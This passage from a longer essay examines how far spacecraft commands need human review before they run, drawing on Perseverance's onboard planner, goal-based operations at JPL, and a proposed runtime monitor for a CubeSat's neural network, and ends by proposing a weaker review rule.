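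The team found 57 anomalies. It fixed some in the flight software and worked around others, partly by adding flight rules for the people who write the daily plans. Putting flight rules on board therefore added to the rules on the ground, as also happens when other developers write a rule instead of repairing a fault.

The engineers also simplified the planner to make it easier to test. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes how they replaced a search for the right heating time with a lookup table, so that the calculation always finishes in a fixed time. They worked out that every other part of the scheduler is also guaranteed to finish. They designed a way to adjust the scheduler's waiting period to its likely running time, but left it out because the gain didn't justify testing the extra software.

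JPL introduced the planner in stages. It rehearsed with the rover on Earth in July and November 2022. Perseverance tested basic functions on Mars three times between May and July 2023, and the final rehearsal on Earth followed in August. More than 150 staff took a training course before JPL switched to the planner.

This is a good deal of evidence, but JPL's tests relied less on complete scenarios than those for EO-1 did. Testing abilities separately is efficient if they don't interfere with each other, but several of the most serious anomalies involved heating, which interacts with nearly everything else the rover does.

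### What reviewers look at now

Reviewers used to check a timetable against each constraint. Now they review the constraints themselves and a simulation of how the day will probably go.

JPL originally planned to simulate a wide range of outcomes for each plan and remove the bad ones. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that the team now simulates only the most likely outcome, approves the plan and reacts to problems if they occur. They argue that this is reasonable because time windows, dependencies and shared equipment leave a rover few orders of activities that differ in any important way. The team also avoids planning sols with very different possible outcomes, such as one that might end in either a drive or a drilling.

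The argument for simulating only one outcome depends on the team's habits as well as on rules. For example, most of the cameras work in daylight, and heating the wheels is much simpler if the rover never drives at midnight. If the team changed such a habit, the argument would be weaker even if the planner stayed the same.

Optional activities depart further from traditional review because the onboard battery floor replaces the energy check on Earth. The ground model of the rover's power is pessimistic, so it often predicts too little energy for everything the scientists want. The team marks some activities as optional, which excludes them from the ground energy calculation, and relies on the planner to run them only if the actual charge is high enough. In Chien's informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96% of the optional activities ran successfully.

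Reviewers also have to look for missing constraints. A master sequence ran commands in the order listed, so photographs listed after a drive were taken after it, even if no one had stated that rule. With a plan file, the planner may schedule the photographs before the drive if they fit better there, unless someone has stated the dependency. A missing line is hard to notice, as NEAR's reviewers found with the abort script.

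Under the master sequence, the margin after each activity protected the next one from delay. With the planner, an activity that runs late can push a drive past its last permitted start, so the team has to give that activity a firm cutoff time. When a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, the ground software now adds a dummy activity 20 minutes earlier. This wakes the rover and starts the heaters early, which uses some extra energy but makes the planner less likely to drop the real activity on a cold morning.

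Hazelrig and colleagues report that by March 2025 the team needed less than six hours on average to plan a single sol, about an hour less than when the planner took over.

### What happens when something fails

The scheduler responds to ordinary failures by making a new schedule. If an activity runs past its cutoff, the rover stops it, runs a cleanup sequence and continues. If an activity fails, the scheduler removes the activities that depended on its success and keeps the others. The rover's older protections still apply, so the flight software settles conflicts between commands, and fault protection can put the rover into safe mode.

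After safe mode, the team goes back to master sequences until the rover has recovered. It also uses them for flight software updates, and used them during the solar conjunction of November 2023, when the Sun blocked communication with Mars. Operators therefore have to stay familiar with the older method.

Before the planner went into use, the team agreed on reasons to stop using it for daily work, including planning shifts that stayed too long, gaps in the ground simulation that left commands unchecked, and almost any strange heating behavior. JPL notes that going back would also have been risky, because staff would have had to use two methods indefinitely, creating more chances for command errors.

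The team has not had to go back for routine planning. By September 25, 2025, the planner had run 384 plans over 656 sols, and Chien reports very few anomalies. If the plans were independent and similar, 384 without a forced return would put the rate of forced returns below about 0.8% per plan, at 95% confidence. This is good evidence that the planner is reliable in the conditions it has met. It is weaker evidence of how often the planner made a poor choice that nobody needed to undo, and some of the people reporting the results developed the planner. A later talk, also called *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026), gives totals of more than 400 plans and 700 sols by December 2025.

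When the planner behaves strangely, the cause can be harder to find than that of an ordinary command error. Hazelrig and colleagues admit that the project uses three different power models and has not reconciled them. Operators also can't see some of the workarounds in the heating software, so the rover's behavior occasionally seems physically impossible.

### What the rover gained

Before the planner came into use, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (2023) forecast that it could reduce energy use by up to 20% and that some campaigns of driving and arm work might take 25% fewer days. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a paper's finding that the planner has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%.

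The 10% figure isn't directly comparable with the forecast, because energy, days and science productivity are different measures. Its meaning also depends on the baseline. A comparison with Perseverance's own sols before October 2023 would include the effects of different terrain, an aging generator and a more practiced team. Simulating the same plans under both methods would remove those differences, but the result would depend on the simulation's accuracy. JPL's test engineers did this for a period of fast driving between sols 385 and 410, to compare the distances the rover would have covered.

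In Chien's informal analysis, optional activities added about 7.7% to the regular ones, which would be a little more than one extra activity per sol at the planner's average of 18. He considers it more valuable that the rover ends its work with more charge and needs fewer sols just to recharge. Counting optional activities would miss that gain, so 7.7% and "more than 10%" could both be right.

In the planner's first weeks, one drive went 70 meters farther than the team had predicted and freed a whole sol for other work. But the battery was sometimes too full to store the energy the planner saved, and about 20% of the savings went to waste. JPL introduced optional activities partly to use that energy on the same sol. Chien and colleagues also report a significant fall in idle time.

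### Rules that stay on the ground

Some flight rules require a person's judgment. On Spirit and Opportunity, the arm had to stay still after a drive until the flight team had verified its clearance. A planner can enforce the wait by keeping the arm still until a confirmation arrives from Earth, but it can't provide that confirmation. Automating the check would require software that measures the ground and determines whether the arm has room, and engineers would have to test that software separately from the planner.

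Other rules may take too much computation for the rover to check, such as a rule that an instrument must not point into the Sun at any moment of a turn. A detailed thermal model also needs far more calculation than a table with 10-minute steps. Engineers can approximate the model and add a margin, but the margin uses up some of the time and energy that the planner was meant to save.

Putting a rule on board may also be possible but not worth the trouble. JPL has left many of the planner's features switched off on Perseverance, including a constraint on data volume, and doesn't plan to use them. Operators have to set each active constraint correctly every day, and reviewers have to understand it when the rover drops an activity.

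Rules with unstated assumptions are the most difficult, because nobody can list them. For example, the 300-second wait may be too short for a very cold Ka-band amplifier. An engineer might remember that in an unusually cold week and ask for a longer wait, but the onboard planner would probably start the modulator as early as the rule allowed. Ground planners often left more time than the rule required, so an onboard planner that removes the spare time can expose a limit that was always slightly wrong.

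### An independent monitor

If the planner misapplies a rule, another program on board could catch the mistake, especially if that program is separate, small and simple enough for people to check thoroughly. Mussot and colleagues designed an onboard verifier on this principle, but they tried it only on a specification, not on an operating satellite.

Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026), in *Glass Box at Orbit*, propose a monitor for CubeSats, which are small satellites built from standard units. A neural network on the satellite would choose actions, such as processing an image, during the 86 minutes of each 96-minute orbit when the satellite is out of contact. The monitor would check each action against six constraints before any equipment received a command:

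| Constraint | Limit |
|---|---|
| Power | Solar power exceeds the load by at least 0.5 watts |
| Temperature | Between −20 °C and 70 °C |
| Collision | The chance of a collision stays below 1 in 10,000 |
| Battery | More than 20% charged |
| Radiation | Extra protection when radiation is likely to corrupt the memory |
| Confidence | The neural network is not too uncertain about its answer |

If an action passes, the monitor approves it and records the result for the ground. If the action breaks a less serious constraint, the monitor substitutes a safe default action and requests early contact with Earth. If it breaks a more serious one, the monitor cancels the action and may put the satellite into safe mode. Checking time grows with the number of constraints and doesn't depend on the size of the neural network, which suits a small computer. Seven more rules, written in temporal logic, cover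 the satellite's behavior over time.

The printed constraints still need work. In the Earth's shadow the solar panels produce nothing, so no action that uses power could satisfy the first constraint, even with a nearly full battery. The monitor checks the temperature and battery limits against the satellite's current condition, not the condition the action would cause. An action that starts two minutes before the satellite enters shadow could pass both checks and then drain the battery in the dark. The temporal rules would have to prevent that. Perseverance's planner handles this by predicting the charge to the end of the plan, as in the illustration.

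Each approved action also carries a score from 0 to 1, meant to explain the decision to the ground. The score is a weighted share of the constraints that the action satisfied. Because the monitor approves an action only if it satisfies all of them, every approved action would score 1.

The monitor isn't fully independent of the neural network, because they rely on the same model of the satellite's power, temperature and orbit. If that model estimated the battery's charge at 30% when it was 15%, the network could request an unsafe action and the monitor would approve it. A monitor that read the battery's voltage directly would be a better check on this kind of error, although a faulty sensor could also cause it to make mistakes.

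Barma and colleagues have run their system only in simulation and plan to use real hardware later. They checked the temporal rules with automated tools, which can show whether the rules are consistent with the constraints but not whether the limits suit a real satellite. A useful next test would feed the monitor deliberately unsafe actions and wrong sensor readings, then count the unsafe actions it stopped and the safe ones it blocked.

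The second count matters because stopping is not always safe, as NEAR's aborted burn showed. A monitor that blocked a heater or a scheduled transmission because of a bad reading could endanger the satellite.

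## The argument for reviewing commands before they run, premise by premise

The strictest rule a mission could adopt is that no command runs unless a person has examined it first. Perseverance already breaks that rule, because its onboard planner wakes the rover and runs its heaters at times that nobody on Earth has approved. But engineers who distrust unreviewed commands have good reasons, and the reasons fit together into one argument:

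1. A bad command can end a mission, and nobody can travel to the spacecraft to repair it.
2. People on Earth find errors that checks on board would miss.
3. A reviewer can judge a fixed sequence, but not every plan that software might produce.
4. Waiting for review costs little.
5. Somebody has to answer for each command.

Review is worthwhile if a bad command can be fatal and reviewers find errors that software misses. If nobody can judge all of a planner's possible plans in advance, reviewers have to wait until the actual commands exist, which is acceptable if the delay does little harm. Accountability is a separate reason for review, and it would still apply if reviewers never found an error.

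### Harm that nobody can undo

Rover drivers have strong reason to believe that one bad command can end a mission. *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) attributes part of their caution to Spirit, which sank into soft soil in 2009 and never got out. People on Earth planned Spirit's routes, so the case shows how serious a mistake can be, but not that review prevents mistakes.

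The obvious objection is that most commands do no lasting harm. In the Curiosity campaigns that Gaines and colleagues studied, the ChemCam instrument sometimes missed its target rock, some photographs were badly lit, and the team had to repeat a measurement with the arm's X-ray spectrometer. The repeat delayed the campaign's work by one sol. Mars Observer's managers had similar mistakes in mind when they stopped examining commands that couldn't endanger the spacecraft.

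Defenders of review can reply that a command is harmless only in certain conditions. Mars Observer's instrument commands were harmless because of the spacecraft's design, which no command could change. Mars Global Surveyor's limits on solar panel movement were instead stored in memory, and its operators had every reason to think that turning the panels was routine until a command with a faulty memory write removed those limits.

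The danger of irreparable harm therefore justifies individual review of commands that can cause such harm directly and commands that can change the limits that keep ordinary commands safe. It doesn't justify the same scrutiny for every command to take a photograph.

### What reviewers know and what sensors measure

The Aerospace Corporation's guide and the board that investigated NEAR's failed burn both recommend that experts check important commands, on the assumption that experts notice things software doesn't.

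However, reviewers compare commands with a prediction, while onboard sensors measure what has actually happened. Some Curiosity staff told Gaines and colleagues in interviews that inaccurate predictions of power and duration led the team to restrict the rover's work unnecessarily. Hazelrig and colleagues report that Perseverance's onboard planner has carried out plans that would have broken the power limits under any earlier method, and that its flexible scheduling has prevented several minor faults.

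A correct measurement can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Mars Global Surveyor's sensors correctly showed that a battery was hot, but its software misidentified the cause. An engineer who knew that the orbiter had just turned the battery's side toward the Sun might have interpreted the reading correctly.

People on Earth also know about things that no sensor on the spacecraft reports. While Curiosity was surveying an outcrop called Pahrump Hills, comet Siding Spring was about to pass close to Mars. During planning, the team found that the survey conflicted with high-priority observations of the comet and postponed the survey for three sols. An onboard planner could have made the same choice if somebody had first recognized the conflict and entered both activities and their priorities.

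Reviewers are therefore better placed to find mistakes about what the commands are meant to achieve, and onboard checks to find mistakes about the spacecraft's present condition. A mission has good reason to keep both. But a reviewer who knows the commands' purpose could also use that knowledge to review a list of goals, so this premise doesn't show that people must read each command.

### Judging a plan that does not exist yet

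Europa Clipper's engineers preferred a recovery plan that people could approve beforehand. Their preference was reasonable, because software that may reorder and skip even ten telescope visits can produce millions of different sequences.

JPL's Mission Data System group proposed that people review goals instead of commands. *Toward a Standard for Goal-Based Operations* (2006), a set of slides from a GSAW workshop session that JPL's Daniel Dvorak chaired, defines a goal as an explicit statement of what the operator wants. The spacecraft's software then chooses how to achieve it. In the slides, flight rules are part of the operator's intent, so they go to the spacecraft along with the objectives.

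In the Mission Data System, a goal is a constraint on a state variable, as Ingham (2006), in *Goal-based Operations*, explains. A state variable represents one changeable fact about the spacecraft, such as its position or whether a switch is on. The operator writes a high-level goal, and the software uses a model of the spacecraft to add the supporting goals. For the Ka-band radio, the result might look like this:

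| State variable | Constraint | Who adds it |
|---|---|---|
| The day's data | Sent to Earth between 14:00 and 14:30 | Operator |
| Modulator | On throughout the transmission | Software |
| Amplifier | Warm whenever the modulator is on | Software |

The control software chooses when to turn on the amplifier, instead of following a written command such as "turn on the amplifier at 13:55", and it can skip the warm-up if the amplifier is already warm. In an abstract on JPL's page of Mission Data System publications, Dvorak contrasts this with ordinary sequences, for which planners on the ground work out the objectives and safety constraints but send the spacecraft only the commands. Its software therefore can't check whether the commands still serve their purpose.

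The workshop slides claim that goals are easier to read and verify than sequences. The example partly supports this, because "amplifier warm" gives the reason for the rule, while "wait 300 seconds" gives only a number. Another abstract on the same page describes a way to verify goals automatically. The method, by Braman, Murray and Ingham, converts a set of linked goals into a form that a model checker can search for unsafe behavior, including after a failure. They demonstrated it on an example task.

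The weak point is the model. If the software is simply set to count the amplifier as warm after 300 seconds, it would turn on the modulator too early on a very cold day and record that the goal had been met. A reviewer could also miss the problem more easily than before, because the 300-second figure is now in the model and the plan contains only the word "warm".

*Mission Planning and Execution Within the Mission Data System* (Barrett, Knight and colleagues, 2004) describes a design that separates the software estimating the spacecraft's state from the software controlling it, so engineers can test the estimates separately.

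Ingham also points out that on Deep Space 1, the planner, the executive and the diagnosis program each needed its own description of the spacecraft, and that separate descriptions can come to contradict each other. He proposes moving toward a single description, which would remove the contradictions, but a wrong number in it would then affect every program. Two independent descriptions take more work to maintain, but when they disagree, engineers learn that at least one is wrong.

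Testing reduces the risk but does not remove it. If 1,000 simulated days that are typical of real ones produce no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% per day at 95% confidence, or about two violations in 700 days. If the simulator has the same wrong warm-up time as the planner, even a million simulated days would not reveal the error.

### What operators object to

Operators' objections are not only mathematical. Ingham sums up one attitude among project managers as "If it hasn't flown before, I don't want to fly it", and asks what incentive they have to think otherwise. *A Customer View of Goal-Based Operations for Human Space Exploration* (Hart, Mishkin and colleagues, 2007) lists reliability in operation and acceptance by users among the challenges. According to JPL, the two main findings of a workshop it held in October 2017 were that onboard autonomy affects the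 uplink process and that operators and scientists need to gain trust in it.

Some of this caution was excessive. Hazelrig and colleagues recall hearing that Perseverance's planner would never handle rock sampling because the work was too complex and risky. The rover collected a sample under the planner's control a week after switching to it. But operators still find the planner's faults harder to trace than ordinary command errors. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021), a study of Mars operators' trust in autonomous systems, notes that operators train for months and shadow senior colleagues before taking part. They would need comparable experience to judge goals as well as they judge sequences.

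Goals also need careful reading. JPL's example for a planetary probe calls for more than 15 hours of magnetometer measurements and "5 observations at sun angle 10, 30, 45 if plumes detected". This could mean five observations in all or five at each angle, and the plume condition might or might not apply to the magnetometer. The example is shorthand, and a formal version would have to settle these questions. A reviewer of the finished commands could count the observations.

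One remedy is software that predicts what the spacecraft will probably do when given a set of goals. JPL tried such tools with its scientists, engineers and operators on a simulated mission that repeatedly flew past Neptune and its moon Triton, and reports that they helped users gain trust. Trust is useful only if it is warranted, so a stronger test would measure how often operators correctly predict the spacecraft's behavior.

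The premise is true, because nobody can review every plan a planner might produce. But it supports the strict rule only if reviewing the goals, limits and model is a poor substitute. Perseverance's record suggests that the substitute works when software arranges sequences people have written. Goal-based control would also let software choose the actions inside those sequences, and the evidence for that is thinner. It includes demonstrations by the Mission Data System group, one of them on a prototype antenna array on Earth.

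### What waiting cost Curiosity

Teams show that they believe waiting does little harm mainly by how they schedule their work. Curiosity's team, for example, usually accepts restricted sols instead of working through the night on Earth.

Gaines and colleagues measured what the rover lost under this arrangement. They interviewed 13 members of the operations team for 45 to 90 minutes each. Most defined productivity as the amount of science done per sol, or the number of sols needed to reach an objective. The researchers then went through the plans, reports and telemetry from three campaigns, in which the rover surveyed an outcrop at Pahrump Hills, traveled toward higher layers of Mount Sharp on Artist's Drive, and studied the boundary between two rock formations at Marias Pass.

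| | Pahrump Hills | Artist's Drive | Marias Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sols of direct campaign work | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Sols of campaign work limited by a multi-sol plan | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Sols spent on unexpected extra drives | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Sols with little campaign work after a drive, for lack of data | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Sols on which the team postponed campaign work | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sols of runout | 1 | 0 | 2 |
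| **Total sols** | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Restricted planning shifts | 7 of 9 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Estimated extra hours the rover could have worked | 72 | 62 | 70 |

Pahrump Hills had the most restricted shifts, largely because the campaign happened to start as a restricted period began. It also lost the largest share of its sols, 5 of 19, to missing data after drives.

Gaines and colleagues identify several causes of lost time:

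- **Decisions on Earth.** People had to see new pictures before they could choose rocks to study, plan the next drive or confirm that the rover was stable enough to use its arm.
- **Preparation time.** The team couldn't write and validate enough commands to fill long plans. The rover's computer was active for 12% less time per sol in two-sol plans than in single-sol plans, and 15% less in three-sol plans.
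- **Terrain.** Of 27 drives, 9 were short because the team couldn't see far enough ahead to plan a longer route, and 3 ended in faults.
- **Margin.** The rover often had no use for the time reserved for overruns.

These figures measure the work lost by relying on people on Earth, and reviewing commands is only one part of that reliance. The rover lost time after drives because nobody had yet chosen its next targets. Better software could choose some of them on board, but under the strict rule it would still have to send its choices to Earth and wait for approval, so most of the delay would remain. The rule therefore accounts for only the share of the lost work that onboard software could have done well, and the study doesn't estimate that share.

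The study has limits besides its lack of drilling campaigns. Operations reports omit many ideas that the team dropped early because they seemed too complicated. The researchers also had a reason to look for lost time, since the study was part of a project to raise productivity and Gaines later helped lead the development of Perseverance's planner.

A defender of review could answer that a mission can cut these losses without giving up review. The interviewees suggested shorter planning shifts, better predictions of power use and more relay capacity. They also suggested letting the rover add activities when it has resources to spare, which is close to what Perseverance now does with optional activities. Shorter shifts may not be enough in future. Gaines and colleagues expect new relay orbiters to pass over at less convenient times, which would cause more restricted sols.

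The defender could also say that losing a sol matters much less than losing a rover. A simple model for comparing the two assumes that a rover has the same chance of being lost each year and does equally valuable work each year. If that chance is 10%, the rover will last ten more years on average. A 10% gain in productivity, slightly less than Aerospace America reports for Perseverance's planner, would then make up for one extra percentage point of risk per year. If the yearly chance of loss were 50%, the same gain would make up for five extra points.

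| Yearly chance of losing the rover | Average remaining life | Extra yearly risk that cancels a 10% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 1 percentage point |
| 50% | 2 years | 5 percentage points |

By this reasoning, caution matters more for a new, healthy spacecraft than for an old one. Ingham recommends trying new methods first on technology missions or on spacecraft that have finished their main mission.

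No flight record is long enough to detect an extra percentage point in the yearly loss rate. Perseverance's survival through 656 sols under its planner rules out only a loss rate above about 80% a year. Confidence in the planner has to come from its design, its testing, and the fault protection that still works beneath it. Nobody has shown how many missions review has saved, either.

The harm from waiting also depends on the mission. A probe cruising between planets may lose almost nothing by waiting a day for approval, but Europa Clipper could lose most of a flyby by waiting a few hours. The strict rule is justified only if the premise is true for all spacecraft on all days, and it is true only for some.

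### Who answers for a command

Under the Aerospace Corporation's guide, the operations manager is ultimately accountable. When Perseverance's working group discussed whether autonomy could replace people, one member answered that somebody has to put intent into the system. Neither point means that someone must sign every command. A manager can sign off on the day's goals and limits, much as an engineer who approves a command file for reuse signs off on the conditions in which it is safe to run.

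That signature covers outcomes the signer hasn't foreseen. If an onboard planner drops an observation, the cause could be a low priority, a narrow time window, a pessimistic power model or a bug. Different people are responsible for these causes, and each person can reasonably say the problem was someone else's responsibility. The science team that lost its data would have trouble finding out whom to ask.

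Perseverance's engineers worried about breaking promises to the science and instrument teams and losing their trust. They first wrote the ground software to combine several time windows by keeping only the times that satisfied all of them, but this proved too restrictive. The teams then accepted a looser method that Hazelrig and colleagues expected to work 99% of the time, knowing that it would occasionally fail.

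A mission can stay accountable without reviewing each command if it names an owner for each part, including the goals, the limits, the model and the planning software. It also needs to record which versions were on board, so that people can trace an odd decision to its source. A signature on each command is easier to trace, but the approval process on Mars Observer suggests that a signature doesn't prove anybody thought hard about the command.

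### Three cases where unreviewed commands already run

Fault protection is the most direct counterexample. The command-loss timer acts when the spacecraft has received nothing from Earth, so requiring approval from Earth would disable it exactly when it is needed.

Even if engineers reviewed the response before launch, a review years earlier can miss what happens on the day. NEAR's abort script and Mars Global Surveyor's emergency orientation were both prepared responses that made things worse. In another abstract on JPL's page, Rasmussen (2008) warns that a fault response that seems prudent can have serious long-term consequences, and finds that many designs have become too complex, poorly understood and incomplete.

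Rasmussen also observes that the line between faults and normal operation is becoming less distinct. This is a problem for any rule that allows unreviewed commands only in emergencies. If a wheel slips and the rover changes its path, it isn't clear whether the software is handling a fault or driving normally. Dvorak, Gat and colleagues argue for handling faults within goal-based control, which would blur the line further because the same software would pursue its goals with or without a fault.

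Landing is a harder test because a mistake is almost certainly permanent. A descent through the Martian atmosphere takes about seven minutes, often less than the signal delay, so the spacecraft may have landed or crashed before anyone on Earth learns that the descent has begun. The software therefore has to decide when to open the parachute and fire the engines. On Perseverance, it also compared camera images with a stored map and chose the landing spot.

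Engineers examine and test landing software for years, and missions still fail, as Mars Polar Lander did. But landing shows that whether a person must approve a command at the time depends both on how serious the command is and on whether the spacecraft can wait.

JPL lets Perseverance choose its path between waypoints, even though driving might seem to be the ideal case for the strict rule, since a rover can wait and can also get permanently stuck. Jalopnik's *Mars Rover Can't Escape AI Even On A Whole Separate Planet* reports that during the drives of December 2025 the rover departed slightly from the planned route because of what it sensed.

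Drivers can accept this because a rover can usually stop safely. On Artist's Drive, Curiosity's navigation software classed a large rock as a hazard and ended the drive early. At Marias Pass, two drives ended early because the ground had too few distinct features for the rover to track its position. The team had to plan again, but the rover was unharmed. For NEAR, stopping the burn was itself dangerous.

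Requiring approval of each turn might not make driving much safer. The rover photographs an obstacle from a few meters away, while reviewers often have only distant or orbital pictures of the same ground. Sand is the main exception, and there the drivers rely on the rover's slip limits.

### The rule that is left

The strict rule fails on all three cases, but they don't support letting software run whatever it likes. They are consistent with a weaker rule: **no command should run unless people have reviewed either the command itself or the limits within which software may choose it.** The objections to the five premises add some conditions:

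- If a command could do irreversible harm and the mission can wait, a person reviews that command. For the most dangerous functions, software on board also lacks the means to remove the last inhibit.
- If the mission can't wait, people review the response in advance and test its failure branches as well as its successes.
- Any change to a limit, a model or a stored parameter counts as potentially irreversible, because it can make routine commands dangerous.
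- Software that chooses its own commands has a safe fallback, and some check on it uses measurements or a model that the planner doesn't share.
- A named person answers for each set of goals and limits.

Perseverance's drives meet most of these conditions, because people review the waypoints, keep-out zones and slip limits, and the rover has a safe way to stop. Its planner also meets them fairly well, since people review its constraints and the rover's older fault protection still applies. An onboard planner that could both arm and fire a pyrotechnic device would break the rule if the firing could have waited for controllers on Earth. The CubeSat monitor that Barma and colleagues propose would not be independent enough, because it shares a model with the neural network it checks.

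The weaker rule makes some reviews stricter. A four-byte correction to a solar panel limit would need more scrutiny than the dozens of sequences for a full day of photographs, even though the correction looks trivial.

Engineers who accept this rule could still disagree about which commands are irreversible. A rover can easily back off bedrock but may get stuck in deep sand, and the team sometimes can't tell which surface it will cross. A cautious driver would treat a drive onto any unfamiliar slope as potentially irreversible and ask to review the route in short stages. A colleague who trusted the slip limits to stop the rover in time would approve a longer autonomous drive. To settle the disagreement, they would need to know how often the limits stop a rover while it can still back out.
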